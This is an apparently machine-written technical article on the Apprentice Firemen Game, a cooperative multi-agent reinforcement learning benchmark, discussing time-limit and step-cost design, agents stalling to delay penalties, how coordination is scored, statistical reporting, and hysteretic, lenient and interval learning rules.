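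Under these rules, a mismatched pair does best by stalling, so agents that learn to stall have learned correctly. Two agents with explosives, by contrast, should hurry, because their reward loses 5% of its value with each step of delay. An explosive and a blanket earn 0 together, so that pair gains nothing by hurrying or waiting.

Hiding the partner's colour would remove the warning, but the first agent could still have an incentive to avoid the fire. In the deterministic game, it averages −0.07 when it carries an explosive and its partner picks at random. Early in training it may therefore learn to keep away from the fire whenever it carries an explosive, whatever its partner has.

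Stalling also weakens the game's intended dilemma. Once agents know how to stall, a mismatch earns them about 0 instead of −1. With a random partner, and ignoring the walk, the first agent's averages become 0.27 for the explosive, 0.37 for the extinguisher and 0.13 for the blanket, which moves the blanket from first place to last. If the partner's only alternative to the explosive is the extinguisher, the first agent should choose the explosive once it is 43% confident that its partner will do the same. If the agents can't avoid the penalty, the explosive overtakes the extinguisher at 47%, but the blanket, which earns 0 against either item, remains the best choice up to 56%. A researcher who sees agents choosing explosives might therefore credit the learning method with overcoming a penalty that the agents had learned to avoid by stalling.

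### How much does the 10,000-step limit change?

Palmer and colleagues published enough of their settings to calculate how strongly their step limit discourages stalling, though they do not do so themselves. The result depends on whether an agent can tell how many steps remain, and the AFG's image of the grid does not include a step counter.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a time limit looks to an agent in this position. If it stays in one place for a whole episode of T steps, the episode seems to end there at random, with a probability of 1/T at each step. For a stalling agent in the AFG, that is one chance in 10,000 per step of receiving −1. If V is the value of stalling, then

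V = −1/10,000 + 0.95 × (9,999/10,000) × V,

which gives V ≈ −0.002. A mismatched agent 20 steps from the fire can thus choose between −0.36 for finishing and −0.002 for staying away. For stalling to look as bad as an immediate mismatch, the time-out penalty would have to be about −500, far outside the AFG's range of −1 to 1.

A visible clock would not help, because a mismatched agent never gains by finishing early as long as the time-out penalty is no larger than the mismatch penalty. At the start of an episode, a penalty 10,000 steps away has a discounted value of practically zero. With 20 steps left, its discounted value would be −0.36, but walking to the fire would bring the same −1 sooner.

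A step limit keeps episodes that could run forever from holding up training, and it gives stalled episodes a bad score instead of none. It therefore corrects the scores more than the agents' incentives.

The limit's length creates another problem, because most of the learners that Palmer and colleagues compared train on a memory of their latest 250,000 transitions. A transition records one step's observation, action and reward, and the observation that follows. Twenty-five stalled episodes of 10,000 steps would fill this memory, and only 25 transitions would contain a reward other than 0. Even if only one episode in 100 ran to the limit and the others took 20 steps each, stalled episodes would supply 83% of the stored transitions.

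Palmer and colleagues' algorithm, NUI-DDQN, avoids most of this problem. It keeps a separate memory of 100 whole episodes for each piece of equipment and discards any episode whose total reward falls below the range it has learned for successful coordination. A time-out reward of −1.0 causes it to discard a stalled episode. Palmer also favours storing whole episodes because a memory of single transitions can retain many obsolete ones from when agents still needed more steps. Stalling could therefore have hurt the competing methods more than NUI-DDQN, apart from any effect of how each method treats a mismatch. A count of stalled episodes for each method would show whether this mattered.

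A much shorter limit would reduce the memory problem. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* offers a way to choose one. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the observation that cutting an episode short biases value estimates, because the learner ignores whatever reward would have followed. If no single reward is larger than r, the ignored part is worth at most r × γᵏ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and k is the number of steps between the last situation of interest and the cut. Setting this equal to an acceptable error τ and solving for k gives

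k = ln(τ(1 − γ)/r) / ln γ.

With the AFG's discount factor, a largest reward of 1 and an acceptable error of 0.01, k is about 149. A designer who wants accurate values for the first 100 steps could therefore stop episodes after about 250 steps. Filling the memory would then take 1,000 stalled episodes, and stalling would be worth −0.07 instead of −0.002, which is still much better than a mismatch. But the formula doesn't account for whether agents can finish in time. They move at random at the start of training, and a limit of 250 might cut off most episodes before both agents had found equipment and reached the fire.

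### Charging for every step

A more direct remedy is a small penalty for every step. With a penalty of c per step and a discount factor of 0.95, stalling forever has a return of −c/(1 − 0.95), or −20c. This is as bad as a mismatch when c is 0.05.

At that step cost, a mismatched pair is indifferent between finishing and stalling. Walking 20 steps to the fire costs 0.64 after discounting, and the penalty at the end adds 0.36, for a total return of −1, the same as stalling forever. The walking cost and the discounted penalty add up to 1 at any distance. A slightly higher step cost makes agents prefer to finish, while any lower cost makes them prefer to stall, wherever they are on the grid.

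The same 0.64 is subtracted from the value of a successful trip. Two explosives earn 0.8, which is worth 0.29 from 20 steps away, so the trip is worth −0.35. Agents would still make it because stalling is worse, but even a perfect episode now has a negative value.

A per-step penalty also makes distance matter more. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, two extinguishers become the better choice once fetching two explosives takes three extra steps, rather than six. The following table compares several rules for the deterministic AFG, assuming agents cannot see the clock.

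| Rule | Stalling | Mismatch, 20 steps away | Two explosives, 20 steps away | Extra steps that make two extinguishers better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, no step cost | 0 | −0.36 | 0.29 | 6 |
| −1 after 10,000 steps | −0.002 | −0.36 | 0.29 | 6 |
| −1 after 250 steps | −0.07 | −0.36 | 0.29 | 6 |
| 0.01 per step, no limit | −0.20 | −0.49 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 0.05 per step, no limit | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.35 | 3 |

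The cost of 0.01 is an unattractive compromise, because it distorts the comparison between items without stopping agents from stalling.

Step costs do less damage when agents have only one good outcome to aim for. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) uses a gridworld in which two agents must occupy their assigned targets at the same time. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching both targets ends the episode with a reward of 10. The agents don't have to choose between a risky and a safe joint action, so the step cost only gives them a reason to finish quickly.

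The step penalty makes scores harder to interpret. In one experiment on an open 7 by 7 grid, trained agents earned −1 on average. When a delay forced one agent to stand idle for the first three steps, the average fell to −4. The difference of 3 is the penalty for those idle steps and isn't evidence that the agents coordinated worse. The negative score doesn't mean that they failed, either. To compare returns between maps, a reader has to know the length of the shortest successful episode on each.

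A designer can also penalize time once, at the end of the episode. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food items that may need more than one agent to lift. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used a version with two agents in which every item needs both. They added a terminal penalty to encourage faster collection and described it as "inversely proportional to the episode length".

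Taken literally, this wording would give agents a reason to take longer, because a penalty of 10 divided by the number of steps would be 1 after 10 steps and only 0.2 after 50. Lin and colleagues presumably meant a penalty that grows with episode length, but they give no formula, so someone rebuilding the task could get the sign of the incentive wrong. Their best mean result, out of an empirical optimum of about 0.554, is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of it depends on speed.

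A designer who only wants to study the choice of equipment could avoid both stalling and the effect of distance by giving the reward a fixed number of steps after the second pickup, wherever the agents are by then. Agents could no longer postpone the result of a mismatch, and a longer walk to the fire would not reduce the reward. The walk from the start to the equipment would still matter, but the fire would no longer serve a purpose. A Climb Game repeated for a fixed number of rounds, such as the 25-step version that Bhustali and colleagues use, has the same advantage, because each round gives its reward immediately.

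### Does the task end, or does the episode just stop?

Whatever the step limit, the learning algorithm needs a rule for handling the last step. Pardo and colleagues distinguish two cases that look the same to an observer. In some tasks, the deadline is part of the task, and nothing after it counts. In other tasks, the activity could continue, and the experimenter stops the episode only so that the agent can restart elsewhere and gather more varied experience.

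The difference is in the learning target, the number the learner moves its estimate towards after each step. The target normally includes the learner's own estimate of what the next situation is worth, a practice called bootstrapping.

- If the deadline is real, the target at the last step is the final reward alone. The agent should also see how much time remains, because the same position can be worth a lot with 50 steps left and nothing with two.
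- If the experimenter merely cut the episode off, the target at the last step should still include the discounted value of the next situation. Only an ending that belongs to the task, such as reaching the fire, sets that value to zero.

Pardo and colleagues show the consequences in a small gridworld with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and episodes stop after three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy under a real deadline. An agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off always went for the goal worth 50, which is best if the task continues. A standard agent that did neither headed for the nearest goal even when it could not get there in time, which is wrong in both cases.

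The standard agent went wrong because it averaged conflicting targets. On two thirds of its visits to a cell, it had steps left and added the value of the next cell to its target. On the other third, the episode ended and it added nothing. The agent therefore assigned some of the goal's value to cells from which it could not reach the goal in time. By Pardo and colleagues' formula, a cell four steps from the larger goal gets a value of about 12, although an episode lasts only three steps.

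The AFG combines parts of both approaches. The −1 at the limit makes the deadline part of the task, but the agents cannot see how much time is left. The pseudocode in Palmer's thesis runs an episode until the limit or until a state that ends the task, but does not specify whether the learning target differs between these two endings. The difference hardly affects the incentive to stall, because the limit is so long and the discounting so heavy. If the learner bootstraps after receiving the −1, stalling is still worth about −0.002.

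Correct bootstrapping would not stop the agents from stalling either, because it makes the learner's value estimates more accurate without changing the fact that the task rewards stalling. If Palmer and colleagues had dropped the −1 penalty and treated the limit only as a cut-off, the learner would have estimated the value of a game without a limit, in which a mismatched pair does best by waiting forever.

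If agents can see the clock, a harsher time-out penalty would mostly change when they finish. If the penalty were 2 for a time-out and 1 for a mismatch, an agent would stay away from the fire for almost the whole episode and walk there just before the limit. Pardo and colleagues built a two-state example with this structure, the Last Moment problem, in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for jumping into a trap and loses 1 for each further step it spends there. The best policy is to wait and jump on the final step. An agent that cannot see the clock cannot learn this policy and does best by never jumping.

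Later work mostly treats the distinction between a true ending and a cut-off as settled. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, as standard practice for learners that train on stored experience. In multi-agent work, Bhustali and colleagues stop their maintenance-planning episodes after 50 steps and bootstrap at that point. They model maintenance as a task without a deadline, partly because adding the time step to each situation would multiply the number of situations by the episode length. Their agents therefore do not observe the time step, which is consistent with a cut-off that is not part of the task.

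Bootstrapping is easy to implement incorrectly. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast routines for assigning credit to earlier actions, explains that when a program stores episodes one after another, the record after a cut-off belongs to the next episode. If a learner takes its continuation value from that record, it adds the value of a fresh start, with new positions and no equipment, to an episode in which the agents may already carry mismatched equipment. The program has to save the episode's last state before it resets the grid.

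In a team, the value of continuing also depends on what the partner would have done next. An independent learner estimates that value from past experience with a partner who is still changing, so its estimate can be out of date even when the code handles the step limit correctly.

Mishandled time-outs can also make stored experience less useful. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier gridworld experiment with a limit of 200 steps, in which learning had become much worse as the memory of stored experience grew. When they bootstrapped at the limit, the agent learned much faster and memory size made almost no difference. They attribute the earlier result to old records of time-outs, which become misleading because the agent reaches the limit in different places as its behaviour changes. The experiment used a single agent with a table of Q-values, so the size of the effect may not carry over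 to two neural networks learning together.

### How bad should a time-out be?

If the limit is part of the task, its reward also determines how much risk an agent should accept. Suppose an agent can attempt something that succeeds with probability p, or wait for the time-out. If G is the reward for success, L the reward for the bad ending and O the reward for a time-out, then, ignoring discounting, the attempt is worthwhile when

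p > (O − L)/(G − L).

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) uses a 5 by 5 gridworld in which a single agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, −1 for stepping into lava, and 0 if it times out after 50 steps. An agent in doubt should therefore move on only if its chance of reaching the goal is above 50%. If a time-out also gave −1, any chance of reaching the goal would justify moving on, because waiting would score the same as stepping into lava.

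Kenton and colleagues' evaluation also matched these rewards by counting a time-out as an acceptable failure. They reported the share of new maps on which the agent reached the goal and, separately, the share on which it ended in lava. This let them see that agents that failed on new maps often walked into lava when they could have timed out harmlessly.

The same paper is less consistent in CoinRun, a game in which the agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 5, while a collision and a time-out after 1,000 steps each give −5. Kenton and colleagues still counted the time-out as acceptable and a fall into lava as a catastrophe, so their rewards encouraged less caution than their evaluation did. Discounting reduces this discrepancy, since a time-out far in the future counts for less than an immediate fall, but how much depends on the discount factor.

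The AFG has a similar discrepancy. An agent with an explosive, whose partner has either an explosive or an extinguisher, stands to gain 0.8 or lose 1 by going to the fire. If a time-out were worth 0, the agent should go only when it is at least 56% sure of a match. With the official time-out reward of −1, undiscounted, it should always go. But for an agent that cannot see the clock, discounting shrinks that reward to −0.002, so the threshold only falls to 55%. The agent therefore acts as if timing out carried almost no penalty, while the researcher records a time-out as −1, the same score as when someone is hit by debris.

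Whether that record is fair depends on what the designer wants to measure. Two firefighters who notice a dangerous combination of equipment and hold back let the fire burn but avoid an injury. The time-out and the injury are both failures if the test measures whether agents find the best joint action, but a test of safe behaviour should not give them the same reward.

A deadline can also change how much risk is sensible, even when timing out carries no penalty. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a car stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking succeeds 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of causing a crash that ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for reaching the exit.

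With unlimited time and no discounting, the car should always stay in the queue, since it will eventually reach the exit, after 18 steps on average. If it always overtook, it would crash on about 65% of its trips. With only nine steps, the car has to advance on every step to reach the exit, which it does on 13% of trips if it always overtakes and 0.2% if it always waits. Agents that could see the clock learned to adjust their risk to the remaining time and distance, while agents that couldn't see it settled on fixed mixtures of overtaking and waiting that varied with the random start of the training run.

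If a designer sets a tight step limit and then sees many risky choices, the agents may be responding reasonably to the deadline. In Lin and colleagues' foraging experiment, a language model wrote the agents' policies as code, and both published examples assume a maximum of 50 steps. When an agent is next to food without its partner, it becomes more likely to try to lift the food as the step count approaches 50, even though lifting needs both agents.

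### Checks for a designer

A few calculations and short test runs can reveal most of these problems before a full experiment:

1. Calculate the discounted value of each joint outcome from a typical distance and compare it with the value of stalling. If stalling is better than some outcome, expect trained agents to find out. Repeat the calculation with the step cost included, using the shortest route for each item, to make sure that the best joint action is still best.
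2. Decide whether the limit belongs to the task. If it does, show the agents how many steps remain. If it does not, remove the time-out penalty and bootstrap from the last situation before the reset. A test episode of two or three steps is short enough to check the learning target by hand.
3. Start some episodes with a mismatch already in place and a scripted partner that walks straight to the fire. An agent that finishes when it holds a matching item but stays away when it doesn't is stalling. An agent that fails to arrive in either case probably has trouble finding the fire.
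4. Record time-outs separately, together with what each agent was carrying, and log how much of the training memory comes from episodes that reached the limit. How time-outs then enter the reported score is a separate decision.
5. Run the trained agents again with half and with double the limit, without further training. If many more episodes finish under the longer limit, the original one was cutting off slow but successful pairs. If the additional steps produce only more waiting, the agents are stalling.
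6. Train a few pairs with a time-out reward of 0 and a few with −1, keeping everything else fixed. If the ranking of the learning methods changes, the experiment is measuring how they respond to the time limit as well as how they coordinate.

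## How is coordination scored, and what can a score hide?

A pair of agents that reliably carries out a mediocre plan can have the same mean return (the total reward per episode, averaged over many episodes) as a pair that carries out the best plan unreliably, as the Fireman task's averages illustrate. Researchers have several other measures for telling such pairs apart, but each leaves out some information.

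### The share of correct runs

For the one-shot games, the usual measure is the share of training runs that end on the best joint action. Palmer calls these "correct runs" and trained 1,000 pairs or teams for each combination of settings. Because the measure does not depend on the size of the rewards, it can be compared across games with different penalties. But it treats all failures alike, so a pair that settles on (B, B) and earns 7 counts the same as a pair that keeps incurring the penalty.

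The share of correct runs also depends on when training stops. Palmer tested a method that favours actions whose best result comes up often. He used the Penalty Game, in which agents earn 10 if they all play A or all play C, and incur a penalty if some play A and others play C. With four agents and a penalty of 10, one configuration produced only 5.4% correct runs after 2,000 plays. With penalties of 100 and 1,000, the same configuration reached 97% and 99%. The larger penalties had separated the agents' Q-values sooner, so the agents stopped exploring earlier. Given 3,000 plays, the agents facing a penalty of 10 also settled on a best joint action. Someone who saw only the scores at 2,000 plays might conclude that harsher penalties make coordination easier.

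### Plots of what each agent picks

On a grid, agents keep exploring and a run rarely ends on a single joint action, so it makes more sense to look at the proportion of episodes in which an agent takes each item. Palmer and colleagues plot these proportions in a triangle with one corner for each item. An agent that took the explosive in all of the last 1,000 episodes is plotted at corner A, and one that took each item equally often is plotted in the centre. A line for each agent traces its path through the triangle, averaged over 30 training runs.

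These plots show the direction of learning well, such as a drift towards the blanket, but they don't show how the two agents' choices combine. Suppose each agent takes the explosive half the time and the extinguisher half the time. The plot is the same whether they always match (earning 0.7 on average), choose independently (−0.15) or always mismatch (−1).

Averaging over runs removes more information. If 15 runs end with two explosives and 15 with two blankets, both lines end halfway between the A and C corners, although no run ends near that point. The mean return over these 30 runs is also misleading because it is 0.6, the same as the return for two extinguishers, which no pair chose.

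### The average coordinated reward

Palmer and colleagues also report an "average coordinated reward" for each run, which is the mean reward over the final 1,000 episodes, leaving out those that ended in (A, B) or (B, A). They interpret a value near 0.8 as a sign that the pair has settled on (A, A).

Suppose a pair ends 70% of its final episodes in (A, A) and 30% in (A, B). Its average coordinated reward is 0.8, the highest possible, because the calculation leaves out every mismatch. Its mean return is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 1, or 0.26. The following table compares this pair with other invented pairs in the deterministic game, assuming every episode ends at the fire.

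| Final 1,000 episodes | Mean return | Average coordinated reward | Episodes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (B, B) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 89% (A, A), 11% (A, B) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 70% (A, A), 30% (A, B) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 30% |
| 40% (A, A), 60% (A, B) | −0.28 | 0.80 | 60% |
| 75% (A, A), 25% (A, C) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Both agents pick at random | 0.03 | 0.33 | 22% |

The measure shows which agreement a pair reached but not how often the pair failed to agree. A value of 0.8 does not guarantee that (A, A) was the most common outcome, as the fourth row shows. Values below 0.8 are ambiguous because failures that earn 0, such as (A, C), stay in the average. A pair that sometimes combines an explosive with a blanket can therefore look like a pair that always uses extinguishers.

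Such a measure is useful because most of the learners in these experiments still moved at random at least 5% of the time, so some mismatches may have been accidents, and a few penalties of −1 can obscure which plan a pair was following. But it is an odd choice for testing whether agents that can watch each other's pickups learn to avoid mismatches, which is how Palmer and colleagues used it. In most settings they found higher values in layout 1, which show that pairs reached better agreements there but are at best indirect evidence that they mismatched less often. Counting the mismatches in each layout would have tested that directly.

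Recent work on other tasks does count failures directly. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compares methods in level-based foraging. With two agents that could see the whole grid, independent Q-learners had a return of 0.994 and agents trained with shared information had a return of 0.984. The returns were nearly equal, but the rate of failed attempts to lift food was 0.188 for the independent learners and 0.532 for the agents trained with shared information.

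A low failure rate isn't enough to show good coordination either. Another method in the same comparison had few failed lifts in some settings, but its agents completed little of the task. A pair of firefighters could also avoid every mismatch if both always took blankets.

It also helps to compare agents' scores with what they would get by acting at random. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) studies agents that should take turns with a resource only one can have at a time. Its Q-learning agents scored well on the usual measures of efficiency and fairness, but they took turns worse than agents that acted at random, by as much as 79% on one measure with five agents.

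All of these measures score agents with the partners they trained with, so they don't show how well agents coordinate with partners they didn't train with (cross-play). None of them counts harm separately from the team's reward.

### Where do time-outs go?

Palmer and colleagues call the AFG's time-out reward of −1.0 a miscoordination reward, but it is unclear whether a timed-out episode also counts as miscoordination in the average coordinated reward. The definition of that average excludes the equipment combinations (A, B) and (B, A), but a pair can also time out with two explosives or before one agent has picked anything up.

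The rule for excluding episodes can change the result considerably. Suppose a pair's final 1,000 episodes consist of 900 (A, A) outcomes, 50 mismatches at the fire and 50 time-outs. The average coordinated reward is 0.80 without the time-outs and 0.71 with them. A program that sorted episodes by equipment would drop a time-out only if the pair's equipment was mismatched. One that dropped every reward of −1.0 would remove all time-outs, but in the fully stochastic game it would keep mismatches that earn 0.2.

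Palmer and colleagues do not say which rule they used, and neither does Palmer in his thesis. The triangle plots are similarly ambiguous because they sort episodes by the item an agent carried. An agent that took an explosive and then stalled for 10,000 steps presumably counts towards the A corner, just like one that put out the fire.

### When runs split into successes and failures

Independent learners in these games often end up in one of a few stable outcomes, so the runs of a single method can fall into separate groups. The most common way of reporting results can hide these groups. *GARDEN* (2026), which tests automatically designed rewards for cooperative agents, reports the mean and standard error over 10 runs, as is typical of careful current work. If five of 10 AFG runs ended at 0.8 and five at 0.4, the reported result would be 0.60 ± 0.07, which could be mistaken for 10 pairs that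 all learned to use extinguishers.

Some statistics that are better regarded than the ordinary mean can hide more failures. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of scores and averages the rest. They developed it for summaries over many tasks, where one extreme score can dominate an ordinary mean. But if 15 of 20 runs on a single task reach 0.8 and five get stuck at 0.4, the interquartile mean is 0.8. It discards all five failures, even though a one-in-four failure rate is probably the most important fact about the method.

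Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a plot that avoids this problem. For each possible score, it shows the fraction of runs that scored higher. In the example, the curve would drop from 100% to 75% at a score of 0.4 and from 75% to zero at 0.8, so both groups would be visible. The AFG paper's scatter plots of the average coordinated reward are equivalent, since they show one marker for each run, sorted by value.

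### How many runs are enough?

If half of a method's runs find the best joint action, three runs will all agree a quarter of the time, and the results will seem to have no spread. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for single agents that learn under safety constraints, reports a case of this. On two of its tasks, the 95% confidence interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first few runs happened to agree. Even with 20 runs, the hardest tasks had intervals of about 30% of the mean, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

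For the share of correct runs, the uncertainty follows from simple probability:

| Number of runs | 95% interval if half succeed | Failure rate still plausible if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% to 81% | up to 26% |
| 30 | 32% to 68% | up to 10% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | up to 0.3% |

The 30 runs per setting in the AFG experiments are enough to distinguish a method that nearly always succeeds from one that rarely does, but not to rank two methods that succeed 60% and 75% of the time. Palmer could do 1,000 runs in the one-shot games because each agent had to learn only three values.

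In deep reinforcement learning, where agents use neural networks, three to ten runs are common. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games. It took 50 to 100 runs for the uncertainty in the median score to become acceptable, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers had often assumed were enough. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still differ by 20%.

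*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) favours bootstrap confidence intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed scores. These intervals work less well with few runs on a single task. If all 10 runs succeed, every resample also contains only successes, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100% success, even though the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

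A large table of results can also make chance differences look significant. The AFG experiments cover five versions of three learning methods in nine settings, so comparing every pair of versions in every setting takes 90 comparisons. If the methods were all equally good, about four or five of these comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, recommends correcting for this when a study makes many comparisons.

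A score can also miss rare failures if each trained pair is tested on too few episodes. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, propose a default of 10 training runs, with 32 test episodes after every 10,000 steps of training. A pair that mismatches in 5% of episodes has a 19% chance of showing no mismatch in 32 episodes.

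The proposed final score uses 320 episodes, which would almost certainly reveal the mismatches. However, it is measured on the best joint policy found at any point in training. In a game where pairs can find (A, A) and lose it again, this rewards a method for success it did not keep. Agarwal and colleagues show that the maximum score during training is not comparable with the score at the end. In their study, switching between the two changed results by more than the difference between some algorithms.

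### Tuning for each game

A method's settings can affect its score more than the choice of method does. In the two-agent Penalty Game with a penalty of 10, Palmer ran plain Q-learning with settings that Wei and Luke had tuned for it, and 99.97% of 10,000 runs were correct. When he raised the penalty to 100 and kept the settings, 0% were correct. He then tried an exploration rule that picks higher-valued actions more often and becomes more selective over time. With the best settings for that rule, plain Q-learning reached 99.9% at the higher penalty. A paper comparing a new method with plain Q-learning at that penalty could therefore honestly report either 0% or 99.9% for the baseline, depending on the exploration rule and settings it used.

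Tuning each method separately for each game is fairer to the baselines, but it can overstate how well a method would do on an unfamiliar game. Palmer's lenient learners reached 90.2% in the fully stochastic Climb Game with settings chosen for that game. With the best shared settings he found for his four basic two-agent games, they reached only 70% there, although they did almost perfectly in the other three.

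*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this gap by comparing a method's performance when tuned for each environment with its performance under the best single setting. In a simplified version without rescaling, the lenient learners average about 98% when tuned for each game and 92% with the best single setting, so per-game tuning adds roughly five points. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks methods by their performance with one setting across all environments.

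Choosing the best of many settings also adds luck to the score. Palmer's first search for plain Q-learning covered 28 combinations of learning and exploration rates. If all 28 had a true success rate of 50% and he had run each only 10 times, there would be a 79% chance that at least one succeeded in 80% or more of its runs. With 1,000 runs each, the best would typically succeed in about 53%. A researcher who can do only a few runs should therefore choose the settings on one set of runs and report results from a fresh set.

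### What a report should state

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many also didn't report how often they tested their agents or over how many episodes. The choice of tasks could also determine whether one method appeared better than another. In published results on 14 maps of a StarCraft benchmark, one method clearly outperformed another, but the difference disappeared on a plausible subset of six maps.

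Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that many methods that lead on popular team-against-team benchmarks can do worse than standard methods on fully cooperative tasks. They also want papers to report training times, so that readers can weigh a score against the computing it took.

For a task like the AFG, a report should state:

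- how many episodes of each run ended in each of the nine joint outcomes, with time-outs listed separately
- the mean return next to any average that leaves episodes out, with the number left out
- the result of every run, the number of runs, and an interval for the share that found the best joint action
- which episodes the scores come from, and whether the agents were still exploring in them
- how many settings the researchers tried for each method, how they chose among them, and how each method did with one setting throughout
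- the length and computing cost of training for each method, which differed in the AFG experiments, where lenient learners had 10,000 episodes and the others 5,000 in the settings without civilians
- results for every reward table and layout tested, along with the score of a pair that picks equipment at random

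## Which learning methods find the best joint choice?

When an agent with an explosive receives −1, it cannot tell whether its partner made a temporary mistake or the explosive is a bad choice. Palmer and colleagues used the AFG to compare three methods that use the same kind of neural network but treat such results differently: hysteretic learning, lenient learning and their own interval method, NUI-DDQN.

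### Three ways to treat a bad result

Each method starts from the error δ, the learning target minus the current estimate. Ordinary Q-learning multiplies δ by the learning rate α and adds the result to the estimate, whether δ is positive or negative. Suppose α is 0.1 and an agent's estimate for its last step before the fire is 0.8. If the episode ends with a reward of −1, δ is −1.8 and the estimate falls to 0.62.

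Hysteretic learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses a smaller learning rate for bad news:

- if δ is positive, new Q = old Q + α × δ
- otherwise, new Q = old Q + β × δ, with β smaller than α.

If β is half of α, the estimate in the example falls only to 0.71. The rule is ordinary Q-learning when β equals α and maximum-based when β is zero. Palmer and colleagues tried setting β to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 times α.

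Lenient learning ignores some bad news completely. The probability of ignoring a negative error is

leniency = 1 − e^(−K × T),

where K is a constant and T is a "temperature" that the agent keeps for each combination of situation and action. T starts high and falls as the agent meets that combination again. If K and T are both 1, the leniency is 0.63, so the estimate stays at 0.8 with that probability and otherwise falls to 0.62. Once T has fallen to 0.1, the agent ignores only about 10% of bad results. On average, a lenient learner with these settings therefore resembles a hysteretic learner whose β rises from 0.37 times α towards α itself.

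In the version for neural networks, the temperature falls faster for steps near the end of an episode than for early ones. The value of picking up an item depends on the steps that follow, so the agent should stay lenient about the pickup until its averages for those steps are reliable.

The interval method judges whole episodes. For each piece of equipment, the agent keeps an interval of acceptable rewards. The top is the best reward it has received with that item, beginning with a phase of random exploration. The bottom starts at the same value and drops a little after every episode whose reward comes close to the top. The agent stores an episode for training only if

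episode reward ≥ max(bottom, m − s),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its recent rewards with that item. In Palmer's description, each drop moves the bottom 0.5% of the remaining distance towards −1, so it never gets there. An episode that ends with −1 always fails the test. The agent never trains on it, and the estimate stays at 0.8.

| Rule | Estimate after a reward of −1 | What changes with experience |
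|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.62 | Nothing |
| Hysteretic, β half of α | 0.71 | Nothing |
| Lenient, K and T both 1 | 0.80 (63% of the time) or 0.62 | The agent forgives less |
| Interval | 0.80 | The interval widens |

### What does forgiveness cost?

Forgiving bad results protects the explosive's value from mismatches, but it also inflates the value of any item whose rewards are random. For the hysteretic rule, both effects are easy to calculate. If an action gives a high reward H with probability p and a low reward L otherwise, the estimate settles around

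Q = (pH + (1 − p)bL) / (p + (1 − p)b),

where b is β divided by α. In the partially stochastic AFG, two extinguishers earn 1.0 on 60% of occasions and 0 on the rest. An ordinary learner values them at 0.6, while a hysteretic learner with b at 0.5 values them at 0.75, close to the 0.8 that two explosives earn.

Suppose an agent's partner always matches its extinguisher but fails to match its explosive in some share of episodes, and each failure gives −1. The table shows how large that share can be before the extinguisher looks better.

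| Learner | Deterministic AFG | Partially stochastic AFG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (b = 1) | 11% | 11% |
| Hysteretic, b = 0.9 | 12% | 11% |
| Hysteretic, b = 0.7 | 15% | 9% |
| Hysteretic, b = 0.5 | 20% | 5% |

If the learner gives half as much weight to worse-than-expected results, it can tolerate nearly twice as many mismatches when rewards are certain, but only half as many when the extinguisher's rewards are random. These figures ignore discounting and neural network errors. Palmer and colleagues do not calculate these figures, but their experiments show the same pattern.

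A lenient learner starts out more forgiving than any learner in this table and becomes an ordinary learner as it cools. It can therefore rank the items correctly in both games if fewer than 11% of its explosive episodes still end in a mismatch by the time it has cooled.

### The object-transportation task

Before the AFG, *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer and Bloembergen, 2017) tested the lenient method on a gridworld in which two agents carry an item to a drop zone. The agents leave a room one at a time and take hold of the item from the left and the right. The item moves only when both choose the same direction, and the only reward comes when they deliver it. Agents moving at random agree on one step in five, so a delivery early in training can take thousands of steps.

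Palmer points out that this task does not involve relative overgeneralisation. Agents that pull in different directions lose time but incur no penalty, so they have no safer alternative to cooperating. The task still requires optimism, because an agent gets nothing for a good move that its partner fails to match. In the simplest layout, the shortest solution takes 33 steps. Lenient learners and hysteretic learners with b at 0.7 or below were taking about 37 steps per episode by the end of training, while hysteretic learners with b at 0.8 still needed 529. In a layout with narrow passages, hysteretic learners needed 45 steps with b at 0.5 and 705 with b at 0.6.

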